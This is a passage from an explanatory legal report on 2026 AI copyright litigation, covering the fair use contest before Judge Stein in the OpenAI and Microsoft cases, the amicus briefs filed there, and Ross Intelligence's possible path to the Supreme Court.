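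Mills reports that parties in later cases are citing the settlement's payment per work as a benchmark for damages. That figure is a reasonable starting point for a book that a company took from a pirate site, but a poor guide to the value of a license to train on a book the company bought, since Alsup had ruled that Anthropic did not need such a license.

### The contest before Judge Stein

In April 2025, a judicial panel consolidated a dozen similar suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026, both sides asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. Microsoft's motion argued that training the language model behind its Copilot assistant on books and news articles was fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*.

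The publishers alone are suing over 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion. The total could be much lower, because the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work when calculating statutory damages, and a newspaper issue may be a compilation.

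*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein approved the filing of 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals on 6 November. The record companies' association, the music publishers, PEN America and the economist Joseph Stiglitz supported the plaintiffs. SAG-AFTRA, which had welcomed the framework in March for leaving training disputes to the courts, joined the screenwriters' guilds in also supporting the plaintiffs. The American Library Association, Authors Alliance, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the image generator Midjourney supported OpenAI and Microsoft.

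The Copyright Alliance filed its brief on 29 October. It argued that training a generative model serves no transformative purpose, and that *Warhol* has undermined many of the fair use decisions that OpenAI cites. It distinguished the older technology cases one by one and urged Stein not to rely on *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. It also argued that the knowing use of pirated copies should weigh heavily against OpenAI.

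Much of its case on market harm consists of existing deals, including Amazon's with *The New York Times*, OpenAI's with the publisher Axel Springer, and several between record companies and AI developers. These deals show that at least large copyright owners can sell something to AI companies, but not how much of the price is for permission to train, because many also include current articles, convenient access or the right to display content in a product.

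*AI and Copyrights* (CCIA, 2026) summarizes the brief that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, filed with others in support of OpenAI. CCIA argued that copyright exists to promote progress, not to shield established owners from competition. It described training as copying "for a purely computational purpose", to extract statistical patterns from the text. It compared generative AI to cameras and word processors, which it said helped human creators without replacing them. It also argued that theories of market dilution and lost licensing are based on a misunderstanding of fair use.

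The point about progress does not favor OpenAI as clearly as CCIA suggests. Copyright is supposed to serve the public, but it does so partly by letting people earn money from writing. The comparison with cameras also has a weakness, because camera makers did not have to copy millions of paintings to build a camera, and OpenAI has to justify that kind of copying. CCIA's account of training as computation is a better argument, and two California judges accepted something close to it. *Ross* is the main obstacle to that argument, because Ross's copying was also computational and the court still considered the resulting product.

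*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) formally supported neither side, although most of its arguments help OpenAI. Sag called the training "profoundly transformative" and repeated his view that licensing cannot work at the scale of the internet. He argued that deals that provide access to material or avoid a lawsuit do not prove that a wider market exists, which directly answers the Copyright Alliance's list. He also thought that individual rights were a poor fit for the collective harm that authors call market dilution.

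Two of Sag's views could help the authors. He accepted that indirect competition from a model's outputs might count as harm in appropriate circumstances, and he thought OpenAI's use of pirate sources could matter under the fourth factor. But unlike Alsup, Sag would consider the source of the books within a single analysis of the training, so even clear proof of piracy might not be enough for the authors to win.

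A brief from the Human Consent Foundation and the talent agency CAA, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh, advocated no outcome but argued that training licenses are workable. Hendrix observed that this argument helps the plaintiffs. Whether licensing can work at scale may be one of the most important questions for Stein. If it can, the authors have a better claim to lost fees, and OpenAI has a weaker claim that losing the case would stop useful models from being built.

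Rijo reported on 2 November that OpenAI was quoting 20 briefs that back fair use, including the Justice Department's, in its defense against *The New York Times*. The briefs give Judge Stein more detailed arguments on licensing and market dilution than Judge Chhabria had in *Kadrey*, which matters more than their number.

Stein is not known to have ruled by early December 2026. He could decide for either side, or find that the parties disagree about important facts and order a trial. He could also divide the case, for example by ruling that the training was fair use, that the downloads from pirate sites were not, and that a jury should decide whether ChatGPT's outputs copied particular articles.

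### Other cases in 2026

The Third Circuit had ruled for a defendant in another fair use case less than six months before *Ross*. UpCodes runs a searchable database of building codes, some of which include technical standards written by ASTM, a private standards body. In April 2026 the court agreed with a trial judge that UpCodes was likely to succeed in arguing that publishing ASTM's standards word for word was fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026). The standards had become part of the law, and UpCodes was telling people what the law is.

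The case did not involve training, but Ross relied on it heavily because Ross also helped people find law. The comparison fails on an important point, because people have to obey a standard that legislators have adopted and so need its exact words. Ross could give its users the law without copying headnotes, which nobody has to obey. As Sterne Kessler noted, Thomson Reuters also had better evidence of harm than ASTM, which had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking over its market.

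No appeals court is known to have ruled on training a model that generates text, music or images. Plaintiffs continue to file suits with claims that a fair use ruling may not resolve. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it had scraped their sites and bypassed technical protections. The second claim concerns how Anthropic gained access to the articles, so the company might have to answer it even if a court held that training on them was fair use.

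### Routes to the Supreme Court

*Ross* is the case closest to reaching the Supreme Court. Soon after the September ruling, Ross announced that it planned to seek review there, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported that Ross first asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question." The court refused on 2 December, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026). Ross's lawyer, Yaira Dubin, said that the ruling exposes AI developers to severe liability and confirmed that Ross plans to petition the Supreme Court.

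A party normally has 90 days after a denial of rehearing to petition the Supreme Court, which gives Ross until 2 March 2027 unless the Court extends the deadline. Four of the nine justices must vote to take the case. They accept only a small fraction of petitions and tend to prefer questions on which appeals courts disagree. No other appeals court has ruled on AI training, so there is no disagreement yet. Most of the headnotes in the lawsuit also await a trial, and the justices often let a case finish before they review it.

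The justices could take *Ross* anyway because of the amounts at stake in the other AI cases. If they took it before the summer of 2027, they would probably hear argument in the term that starts that October and decide by mid-2028. But *Ross* would be an awkward case for a general rule about AI. The company closed years ago, its tool was not generative, and it copied from a direct competitor. The Court could affirm on those facts without saying much about generative tools like ChatGPT.

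The OpenAI litigation would raise the question about generative AI directly, but it is at an earlier stage. The losing side would appeal to the Second Circuit after a final judgment, or earlier if Stein and the appeals court allowed it, as happened in *Ross*. The *Ross* appeal took about nineteen months from Bibas's ruling to the Third Circuit's. If Stein ruled in January 2027 and the Second Circuit took as long, its decision would come in August 2028, and a Supreme Court ruling might follow in 2029 or 2030. The Ninth Circuit could reach the issue sooner through one of the California cases. If it held that training a language model is fair use and the Second Circuit disagreed, a company could train on the same books lawfully in San Francisco but not in New York, and the Supreme Court would have much more reason to take up the issue.
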